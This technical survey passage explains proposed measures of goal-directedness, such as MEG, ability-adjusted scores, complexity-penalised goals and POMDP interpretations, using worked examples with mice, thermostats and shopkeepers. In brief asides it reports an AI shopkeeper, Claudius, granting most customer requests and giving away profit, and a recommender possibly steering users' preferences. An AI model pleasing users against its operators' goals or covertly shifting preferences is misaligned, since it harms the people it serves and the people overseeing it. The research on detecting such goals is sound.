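Four balloons are easy to list, but the possible goals of a large system are not. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replaced the list with random sampling. They draw a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | sampled through rewards) / P(π | sampled uniformly from all policies).

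These probabilities are hard to calculate in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies of each kind. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives G = 4. In other versions, they assign rewards to only a few states, as a stand-in for simple goals.

The first test used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. A more complex neural network was not significantly better than logistic regression.

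Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard 500-state test environment in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones, but tests on other policies were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected lower ratings, but the ratings stayed about the same.

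They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in a text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations for one set of problems could still rank copies trained on another set by how sparse their training signal was. Xu and Rivera caution that it may have detected features of the fine-tuning process. Also, a model that learns from fewer tokens is still learning to predict text, so the classifier may not measure whether the model has a goal.

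The method also drops an important part of the original comparison, the simple devices. Uniform sampling treats a simple policy, such as running in circles, as no more likely than any other. A high score therefore means that reward-seeking explains a policy better than chance does, but a simple reflex might explain it even better.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that classifiers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, the classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that this is because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is narrow, since its tasks involved sorting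 points rather than planning, and its classifiers used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activations. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system.

The error rate ε also does not separate lack of effort from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its measured capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore build a poor tower and still score 1.

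A system's mistakes can also favour particular wrong actions, whereas the ε rule assumes they are spread evenly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids towards a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it 67% of the time. An observer whose only goal hypothesis was "reach the goal square" would treat the detours as noise. Either a second goal of collecting keys or a device rule for approaching them could predict the detours better, but Arghal and colleagues compared the model only with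 the optimal policy.

They also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations and found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that look like errors on the real grid may therefore be reasonable on the model's map. Orseau and colleagues' general method allows an agent to have a wrong model of its environment, but their gridworld planner always used the true map.

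## Measuring how well one goal predicts behaviour

The agent-device test needs a list of possible goals, a set of devices and a prior for each. Often an investigator already has one goal in mind, such as profit, and wants to know how much it helps predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares predictions based on a utility function with chance predictions, and does not use devices.

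### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, so getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

This hypothesis doesn't specify how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy could reach, here anything from −1 to 1. For each one, they take the policy that reaches it with the highest entropy, meaning that its actions are as random as that expected utility allows. Any less random policy would assume something about the mouse beyond its goal and its success. The score is how much better than chance the best of these policies predicts the actual one:

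MEG = max over π′ of E [ Σ (ln π′(action | situation) − ln(1/n)) ].

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

For a single decision, these policies follow the soft-optimal rule, so only β varies. The model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 when β = ln 2. Its predictive accuracy is then

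0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for chance. The score is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the accuracy is 0 and the score is 0.69.

The score also measures the strength of the evidence for a goal. On average, each decision by the first mouse multiplies the odds of the cheese hypothesis against chance by e^0.19, or 1.21. If the odds start even, twenty decisions bring them to about 47 to 1.

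An investigator who has only a record of actions can instead estimate the score by averaging over that record. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but choosing β to fit the same record biases it upward. A mouse that decides by coin toss has a true score of 0, but if it happens to find the cheese 14 times out of 20, its estimated score is 0.08. The error shrinks as the record grows.

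### Rescaling, influence and the maximum

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged, because the investigator fits β afresh each time. An older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property if one uses a utility function in it directly, because β is then fixed at 1. Doubling the utilities would then improve the accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that always finds the cheese, but worsen it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below chance, for the mouse that finds it 80% of the time.

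The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot influence. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this result for a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every behaviour scores 0, the highest score available there, so they conclude that all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. They make a similar point about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These cases are a problem if the score is supposed to measure how much the mouse wants something, but less of a problem if it measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because a hungry mouse cannot show its hunger in a grid without cheese.

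The score can't fall below zero, because the uniform policy is always among the candidates. It can't exceed the sum of ln n over all decisions, because a prediction can at best give probability 1 to the action taken. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. When several actions are equally good, the most random optimal policy divides its probability among them, so the score is lower.

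Scores for tasks of different lengths are hard to compare because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that chooses correctly 55% of the time scores about 1.0 over 200 choices, which is more than the 0.69 that a mouse that always chooses correctly scores over a single choice.

### Maximising and minimising

The rationality parameter β can be negative in MEG, which means the modelled agent prefers worse outcomes. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time is best predicted with β = −ln 2 and scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that seeks it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that doing very badly by accident can be as unlikely as doing very well by accident.

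The sign of β matters more in the shop, where profit and pleasing the customer were exact opposites. Claudius granted sixteen of twenty requests. Encoding those decisions using the goal of pleasing the customer takes 14.4 bits at the best β, which is 5.6 bits fewer than chance. The profit goal with a negative β makes identical predictions, so it also scores 5.6 bits. Someone who reported the score without the sign could present Claudius as strongly directed at profit when it was giving the profit away.

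MacDermott and colleagues suggest correcting this by making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random on the utility function. Pleasing would then score 5.6 bits and profit −5.6. They use the unsigned version in their paper for simplicity.

### Computing the score

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, including its later mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with an existing algorithm called soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. Let Q(a, s) be the value of action a in situation s. For the last decision it is just the expected utility. For earlier ones,

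Q(a, s) = E [ U + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(a′, s′)) ],

where U is the utility at this step, s′ is the next situation and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the next step offers two actions worth 1 and 0, and β is 2, that step is worth ½ × ln(e² + 1) = 1.06. A soft-optimal agent would earn only 0.88 there on average. The other 0.18 is a bonus for randomness, which makes the resulting policy the most random one at its level of success.

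When the utility function is known, only β remains to be found:

1. Start with any β and compute the soft-optimal policy.
2. Subtract the expected utility of this policy from that of the actual system.
3. Change β by a small multiple of the difference, and repeat until the difference vanishes.

The mouse's expected utility is 0.6. Starting from β = 0, each step adds the full difference between 0.6 and the expected utility the model predicts, so β becomes 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. For a perfectly optimal system, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

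Under this procedure, the known-utility score depends on the system only through its expected utility, because every system scores zero at β = 0 and no other property of the system affects the rate at which accuracy changes with β. Suppose a mouse always finds cheese on the left but finds it only 60% of the time on the right. It succeeds 80% of the time overall and so scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that does equally well on both sides, even though it clearly prefers going left. The score measures how much evidence the performance provides, given how easily chance could have produced it, and ignores every other pattern in the behaviour.

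Sometimes the investigator doesn't know what the goal might be. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. Their second algorithm represents the utility function with adjustable parameters, for instance as a neural network, and adjusts them together with β to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck at a locally best solution, so it gives a lower bound on the true score.

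To use either algorithm, the investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment, because a log of what the system did doesn't show what alternative actions would have led to.

### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for a cliff square, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would.

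The first experiment used policies that take a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. The unknown-utility score comes from a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square. These are five of the nine settings, with scores in nats.

| Probability of a random action | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
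| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the actions become more random, apart from a tiny rise in the known-utility score at the end. At ε = 0.1, the true reward function gives odds of about 11 to 1 against chance, while the fitted one gives over 200 billion to 1. A likely reason for the gap is that random moves near a cliff greatly reduce the expected reward, which is all that the known-utility score depends on. The neural network can fit a utility function under which the same moves reduce expected utility only slightly.

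In the second experiment the policies were optimal, but the goal region varied from one square to four along the top row and the right-hand column.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. As the region grows, the known-utility score roughly halves, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. The search also has limits, since the unknown-utility score in the first row is only 34.3. It would be at least 37.8 if the network could represent the true reward and the search had succeeded.

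### Why a narrower goal fits better

The unknown-utility score stays high in the second experiment because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and rarely visits the others. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts this route better than the reward function the policy maximises. Fewer policies do well on the narrower function, so a policy is less likely to do well on it by accident.

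The same effect occurs without wind or cliffs when a mouse chooses among four doors. Two of the doors have cheese behind them, and the mouse always chooses the first of those two. If it wants cheese, both doors satisfy it equally well, so the best prediction gives each a probability of ½ and the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If it wants what is behind that particular door, the best prediction gives the door a probability of 1 and the score is ln 4 = 1.39.

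The second hypothesis predicts better, but it may still be wrong. A mouse that wants cheese and always breaks ties in favour of the first door would behave exactly this way. Moving the cheese would distinguish the two hypotheses, whereas more trials with the same doors would only increase the narrower goal's predictive advantage. An investigator who searches for the utility function with the highest MEG will therefore tend to find one that is more specific than the system's training goal.

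### Means and ends

The score has a similar bias towards outcomes that are close to the action. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about pseudo-terminal goals, their term for means that look like ends. Let T be a set of later variables and S a set of nearer ones. Suppose that once S is known, the system's decisions give no further information about T. Then the score for S, using the best utility function over S, is at least as high as the score for T.

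The proof translates any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value s of the nearer variables the utility that it leads to on average:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_T(t).

Because of the screening off, P(t | s) does not depend on the policy, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The two functions therefore have the same maximum-entropy policies, and U_S predicts behaviour as well as U_T does. Other functions over S may predict it better.

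For example, a mouse can enter one of three rooms. Rooms A and B each contain cheese half the time, room C never does, and the mouse always enters A. A desire for cheese scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. A utility function that assigns ½ to each of rooms A and B and 0 to room C also scores 0.41, as the proof requires. A utility function that rewards only room A scores ln 3 = 1.10.

MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because an investigator does not have to look far into the future for signs of a goal. If a system's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's variables, the system must be at least as directed at tomorrow's outcomes as at next week's. However, the score cannot distinguish means from ends in such cases. If Claudius wanted only its owners' approval, and they judged it by profit alone, it would score at least as high for wanting profit as for wanting approval.

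The condition fails when a system wants different means in different circumstances. In the first example, the side the mouse goes to does not screen off the cheese, because the cheese may be on either side. A mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time, so it scores 0 for wanting to be on a particular side and 0.69 for wanting cheese. Varying the circumstances can therefore reveal an end that we would miss in a fixed environment.

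### Which variables to include

The theorem's extreme case is uninformative. A system's actions, together with the situations in which it takes them, screen off everything that follows, so no later outcome can score higher than the actions. For a deterministic policy, a utility function that rewards whatever the system does in each situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

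The investigator can avoid this by leaving the actions out of the utility function, for example by using only states of the environment. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions for their length. Leaving out the actions only partly solves the problem, because in a grid without wind the change in position usually reveals the action.

The opposite mistake is to leave out something the system cares about. Suppose someone randomly picks left or right and tells a mouse to go that way, and the mouse always obeys. The mouse scores 0 for any utility function over places alone and 0.69 for one over places and instructions. The same applies to AI systems that take their task from a prompt, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction as a variable.

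How finely we record the variables also matters. Suppose a mouse faces two doors on the left and two on the right, and always chooses one of the left-hand doors at random. Recording the exact door gives a score of ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. Recording only the side gives the same score, ln 2 = 0.69. If we divide each score by its maximum, the coarse level gets 1 and the fine level gets 0.5. As with effective information, the division favours the coarser description, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.

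### Almost identical policies

MEG averages over the situations that the system actually reaches, so one different action can change it completely. For instance, two mice each choose between two corridors. Each corridor has ten left-or-right decisions and the same amount of cheese to win. Both mice would make every decision correctly in the first corridor and at random in the second. The only difference is that one enters the first corridor and the other enters the second. The mouse in the first corridor scores 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 nats, and the mouse in the second scores 0.

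MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that examining behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict well in familiar situations. They also propose applying MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input, which would make the score depend less on outward behaviour.

### Ability, effort and other agents

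A low score can also mean that the system tried and failed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which shares an author with the MEG paper, argues that MEG and similar measures do not separate goal-directedness from ability. Its own score, which adjusts for ability, is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same abilities − random performance).

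Two mice each reach the cheese 80% of the time, and each has an expected utility of 0.6. The first sees the cheese perfectly but sometimes wanders off. It could have achieved 1, so its GD is 0.6. The second has a poor sense of smell that indicates the correct side only 80% of the time, and it always goes to the side indicated. It could not have done better than 0.6, so its GD is 1. Both mice have a MEG of 0.19 if the investigator records only where the cheese was. If the investigator also records what the second mouse smelt, and treats the smell as the information it acted on, its MEG rises to 0.69. The choice of variables therefore causes part of the confusion between ability and effort.

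It is harder to estimate the best performance a language model could achieve. In March and April 2025, experimenters asked eight models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only with some error. They separately measured how accurately each model estimated a single block's height, then simulated 10,000 builders with the same errors that always stacked the two blocks they believed to be tallest. Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claudius, was one of the two that came closest. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

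GD is negative for a system that does worse than random, so it does not share MEG's ambiguity about minimising. But it requires a known task that divides neatly into subtasks. It measures how hard a model works at an assigned goal, and cannot be used to search for a goal that nobody assigned.

Arghal and colleagues controlled for ability differently, by changing the grid without changing its difficulty. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to their language model's performance. The model made fewer optimal moves as grids became larger and had more walls, although its instructions stayed the same. Limited ability therefore explains the decline on harder grids better than a weaker goal or a preference for certain layouts does.

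All these scores treat one system as the agent and everything else as its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard question this with an example in which two mice race for the same piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so the best move for each depends on how the other decides. An investigator can hold the second mouse's policy fixed and compute MEG for the first, but the result applies only when the second mouse follows that policy. Solving for both policies at once requires game theory, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

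## Charging a goal for its own complexity

A utility function that merely restates what a deterministic system does gets the highest possible MEG score, and excluding actions from the utility function only partly prevents this. Several other proposals weigh the number of bits needed to state a goal against how much the goal explains.

### A broken thermostat that never makes a mistake

Suppose a thermostat's switch is stuck, so that it heats the room at every reading. It is bad at keeping the room near 20 degrees, but if we say that it wants the heater to be on, it never makes a mistake. The same trick works for any deterministic policy π. Define a utility function

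U_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

for action a in situation s. The policy π then gets the maximum in every situation, and any other policy gets less in at least one. A policy that acts at random is optimal too, for a utility function that values everything equally. The claim that a system optimises something is therefore true of every system and rules out no behaviour.

The function U_π is no shorter than the behaviour it explains. Suppose a second thermostat distinguishes 100 temperatures, and faulty wiring has fixed its response to each one at random. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, so specifying the actual one takes about 100 bits. Stating U_π takes the same 100 bits, plus a few more to turn the list of responses into a utility function.

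The goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" and the device rule "heat below 20 degrees" both stay the same length however many temperatures a thermostat distinguishes. Penalizing length therefore rules out the faulty thermostat's goal without showing that a working thermostat has a goal.

### Rarity minus length

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that includes such a charge. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

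K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- ζ is the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. It gives a probability for each observation after each history of actions and observations.
- A policy π′ does at least as well as π if its expected utility under U in the environment ζ is at least as high.
- K(π′) and K(U) are the Kolmogorov complexities of the policy and the utility function.
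- ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, which favours simple environments.
- D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a divergence that charges for beliefs that differ from this prior. The charge is high for dogmatic beliefs, which rule out things that ζ₀ allows.

The policy π does as well as itself, so its own complexity must also exceed the two charges by g. This means g can't be large for U_π, which is about as complex as π. The requirement also rules out the trick of attributing to the system a belief that any departure from its actual behaviour would be disastrous, because that belief contains the whole policy and makes the charge for beliefs too high.

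The definition can also be read in terms of how rarely a random policy would do as well as the system. Suppose we draw policies from a simplicity prior, which gives a policy of k bits a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. In a constructed example, the goal takes 20 bits to state, the beliefs are ζ₀ itself and so add no bits, and only one draw in 2⁵⁰ does as well as the system. Any policy that matches the system must then have at least 50 bits, because a shorter one would be drawn more often than that. Subtracting the 20 bits for the goal leaves 30 bits in the goal's favour.

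The subtraction corrects for having many goals to choose from. There are about a million goals of 20 bits, so the chance that a random policy does this well on at least one of them is no more than 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a billion.

If the beliefs are computable, a program could contain the goal, the beliefs and a search routine, and find the best policy by brute force. That program is only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs together, so even a brilliant chess player might seem to have little goal-directed intelligence. Kosoy offers two ways around this problem. One is to use Solomonoff's prior for the beliefs, which is uncomputable, so no program can find the exact best policy for it. The other is to replace K with a measure that also counts the computation used.

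The second version is a weighted sum of the program's length, the logarithms of the times needed to prepare and run the policy, and the memory needed for each. For a neural network, preparation corresponds to training. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the sum as writing the n bits into the program. Under this version, a short goal can have a large g if finding a good policy for it takes a lot of computation.

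Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant in the first version, but nobody can compute g exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. It is also unclear whether a high g identifies a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scores highly enough on two goals, the best policy for either goal is nearly the best for the other. She later said her formal version of the conjecture was probably false, though a different version might be true.

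### Goals that stay short as the environment grows

A related idea is to compare how the lengths of different descriptions grow as the environment gets larger. Consider a policy for leaving a maze, where the map doesn't count toward the description length. A lookup table that gives one of four actions for each square takes 200 bits for 100 squares and 20,000 bits for 10,000 squares. The policy may instead be described as the output of a learning algorithm with a reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else. If stating the reward takes 50 bits and the algorithm 2,000 (both invented figures), this description takes 2,050 bits for any maze. It is shorter than the table only in mazes with more than 1,025 squares.

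A reward function that gives every square its own unrelated value grows with the maze just as the table does, so this test also rules out goals that restate a policy.

A short description alone is not evidence of a goal. "Always go north" is a short description in any maze, but a policy that follows it does nothing to make sure it can keep going north.

The length also depends on what one is describing. A chess program might have 100 bytes of code that recognises checkmate and 50,000 bytes that train a network through self-play, producing a network with a billion bytes of parameters. If the training code fixes its random choices, running it reproduces the network exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes. Describing the network as it runs, without repeating the training, may take the whole billion.

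Adam Shimi's measure, focus, uses four numbers between 0 and 1 for each goal. A goal here is a rule that picks out target states in every environment, and it must have lower Kolmogorov complexity than the policy.

- Complexity is 1 − 1/K, where K is the goal's complexity in bits. It is 0.95 for a goal of 20 bits and 0.999 for one of 1,000 bits.
- Generalisation is how often the policy reaches a target from different starting points in different environments. Shimi subtracts a correction for targets that random actions would soon reach.
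- Efficiency compares the shortest possible route with the route taken. A policy that takes 12 steps where 10 would do scores 0.83.
- Explainability is how closely the policy's actions match those favoured by another policy trained to pursue the goal.

Shimi also measures how well a simple mechanical model predicts the policy and compares this with the goal's explainability. He treats a goal as the system's representative goal if it generalises about twice as well as any other. If no goal does, the system has no clear representative goal.

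The limit on complexity excludes goals above a cutoff but does not penalize complexity below it. A 999-bit goal is accepted for a 1,000-bit policy, although it may restate almost everything the policy does. Unlike MEG, explainability also changes when the utility function changes in ways that leave the preferences it represents the same. Explainability measures the value lost by choosing an action as a fraction of the best action's value. If the best action is worth 10 and the chosen one 8, the loss is 20%. Adding 90 to both values reduces the loss to 2%, although the preference is the same.

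### Five ways to split one policy

All these proposals assume that the system is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

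For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Suppose a shopkeeper refuses every discount except to customers who plead. All these pairs produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Seeks reward, but gives in when customers plead | Profit |
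| The same planner applied to the opposite of the reward | Loss |
| Ignores the reward and does what this shopkeeper does | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action this shopkeeper takes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action this shopkeeper takes |

The second pair describes an agent that wants to lose money but is so bad at it that it makes as much as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. They prove that, for any policy, all three are within a constant of the complexity of the simplest compatible pair.

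The proof starts with the simplest compatible pair. A program can generate that pair, apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, and then wrap the policy in one of the degenerate pairs, for example by adding the instruction "ignore the reward and do this". The wrapping takes only a few bits in a reasonable programming language, so the degenerate pair is at most that much longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the reward takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so a profit-seeker and its loss-seeking counterpart are about equally complex.

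The theorem depends on the language being reasonable in this sense. A language could encode the intended pair as a single 0 and give every other pair an extremely long encoding, but then choosing the language would amount to choosing the pair.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. The ambiguity matters if the observer then tries to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer does, some reward function makes the observer's regret (the best achievable reward minus the reward obtained) at least half the maximum possible.

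### Is the intended split the simplest one?

A degenerate pair can be nearly as simple as the intended one and still be far less probable. If the intended pair takes 10,000 bits and a degenerate one 10,030, a prior that halves with every bit favours the intended pair by about a billion to one. The theorem would then pose little problem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest one, which they call a conjecture and support with informal arguments.

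Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair that matches human judgements about rationality has to state which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one study they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A complete description would have to give the strength of this bias for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs leave all this out, since two of them treat every action as optimal and the third treats every action as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for splitting a policy in the intended way.

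One objection is that this shows that the intended pair contains a lot of information, but not that the policy has a shorter description. If a person's behaviour results from desires and biased planning, stating those desires and biases may be the shortest way to generate it. In that case, a degenerate pair would have to contain the intended one. The objection adds that a similar argument would apply to physics, where one can also invent strange combinations of laws and initial conditions that produce the same events.

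The defence is that physicists need laws to predict events, whereas here the observer can already predict everything the agent does and uses the split only to identify what the agent wants. Also, if the biases could be derived simply from the policy, someone might have found the derivation by now. That is weak evidence, so the conjecture remains open.

The objection works better against the degenerate pairs than against the reversed one. If "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" take equally many bits in a language, the profit-seeker and its opposite may be equally complex in that language. Simplicity then gives no reason to prefer either, even if nothing simpler than the intended pair generates the behaviour.

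### What each proposal assumes

The methods for measuring goals avoid some of these pairs by restricting which planners or goals they consider.

| Method | Utilities that restate the policy | The reversed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and device mixtures | Excluded by listing the goals in advance | Not excluded, because the error rate can be near 1 |
| MEG | Excluded by leaving out actions or charging for length | Excluded only if scores below chance count as negative |
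| Goal-directed intelligence | Excluded by charging for the goal | Excluded because the system does badly on it |
| Goals as short descriptions | Excluded because they grow with the environment | Excluded by assuming a planner that maximises reward |
| Focus | Partly excluded by a limit on complexity | Excluded because the system rarely reaches the goal |

Goal-directed intelligence has no separate planner to adjust. The goal "nothing matters" gets no credit, because even the simplest policy does equally well on it. For a shopkeeper that makes a profit, the goal of making a loss gets little credit, because many short policies do better on it. The method assumes that a system wants what it is good at bringing about.

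This assumption causes a different problem when a system makes systematic mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal "profit" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2⁵⁰ earns as much profit as a shopkeeper who gives in to pleading. The goal "profit, except from people who plead" takes 28 bits, but only one policy in 2⁶⁵ does as well on it as the shopkeeper. Subtracting the length of each goal leaves 30 bits in favour of the first and 37 in favour of the second. The measure would therefore count the weakness for pleading as part of what the shopkeeper wants.

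That answer may be right if the shopkeeper cares about people in need, but wrong if it regrets every such sale. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions needed to decide such cases normative, because these assumptions define what counts as a reasonable reward or a rational plan. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. They hope the rest can be inferred from a small set of them and enough data.

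### States that can stand for beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs, instead of comparing how well different descriptions predict its behaviour. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent's actions affect a state it cannot see. The agent receives signals that depend on this state, and its rewards depend on the state and the action.

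Biehl and Virgo interpret a machine by assigning each of its internal states a belief about the hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if the machine meets two conditions.

1. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives for that input.
2. In every internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

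The first condition comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, 2021), which covers systems that form beliefs but do not pursue goals.

The main example in the 2022 paper is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If m is below 0.1188, the machine takes action 1, and otherwise it takes action 2. When m is 0, the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It takes action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The signal "1" has probability 0.2 if the new hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. After receiving that signal, the machine should therefore believe in hidden state 1 with probability

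(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's own rule does move m from 0 to 0.25.

The example also shows how easily a goal can be reversed. The paper labels the numbers as rewards, but the example works only if we read them as costs. When the machine is certain that the hidden state is 1, it takes the action worth 0 rather than the one worth 4. If the numbers were rewards, its later gains would be too small to make up for this. The machine minimises these numbers very well, so reversing their sign changes whether it looks perfectly rational or perfectly irrational.

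A system can reason consistently even if its beliefs are false and its model describes an environment that does not exist. The level of description is part of the interpretation, which can coarse-grain the system by mapping several internal states to the same belief. The test is limited in practice because updates have to follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a network that only approximates the correct beliefs would fail.

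Biehl and Virgo prove that some machines have such interpretations but do not claim that the interpretations are unique. Their definition also allows a version of the broken thermostat's goal. For any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs, we can assume that the hidden state always equals the machine's internal state, and that the goal rewards, in each hidden state, only the output the machine gives there. Under these assumptions, the machine's beliefs are always correct and its outputs are always optimal. The paper does not discuss this construction, but it follows from the definition. Excluding goals that restate a policy therefore requires a separate penalty for complexity in addition to consistency.

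### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's outward behaviour. In their framework, an interpretation combines a goal with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. An event called success may occur at each step, and a policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. They prove two results about which systems have interpretations.

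- Every system, deterministic or random, is optimal under at least one interpretation. The interpretation may be trivial, for example one in which success is impossible whatever the system does.
- A system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour under some interpretation if and only if the system is deterministic.

The second result is about unique optimal behaviour, not a unique interpretation. A deterministic system generally has many interpretations under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one.

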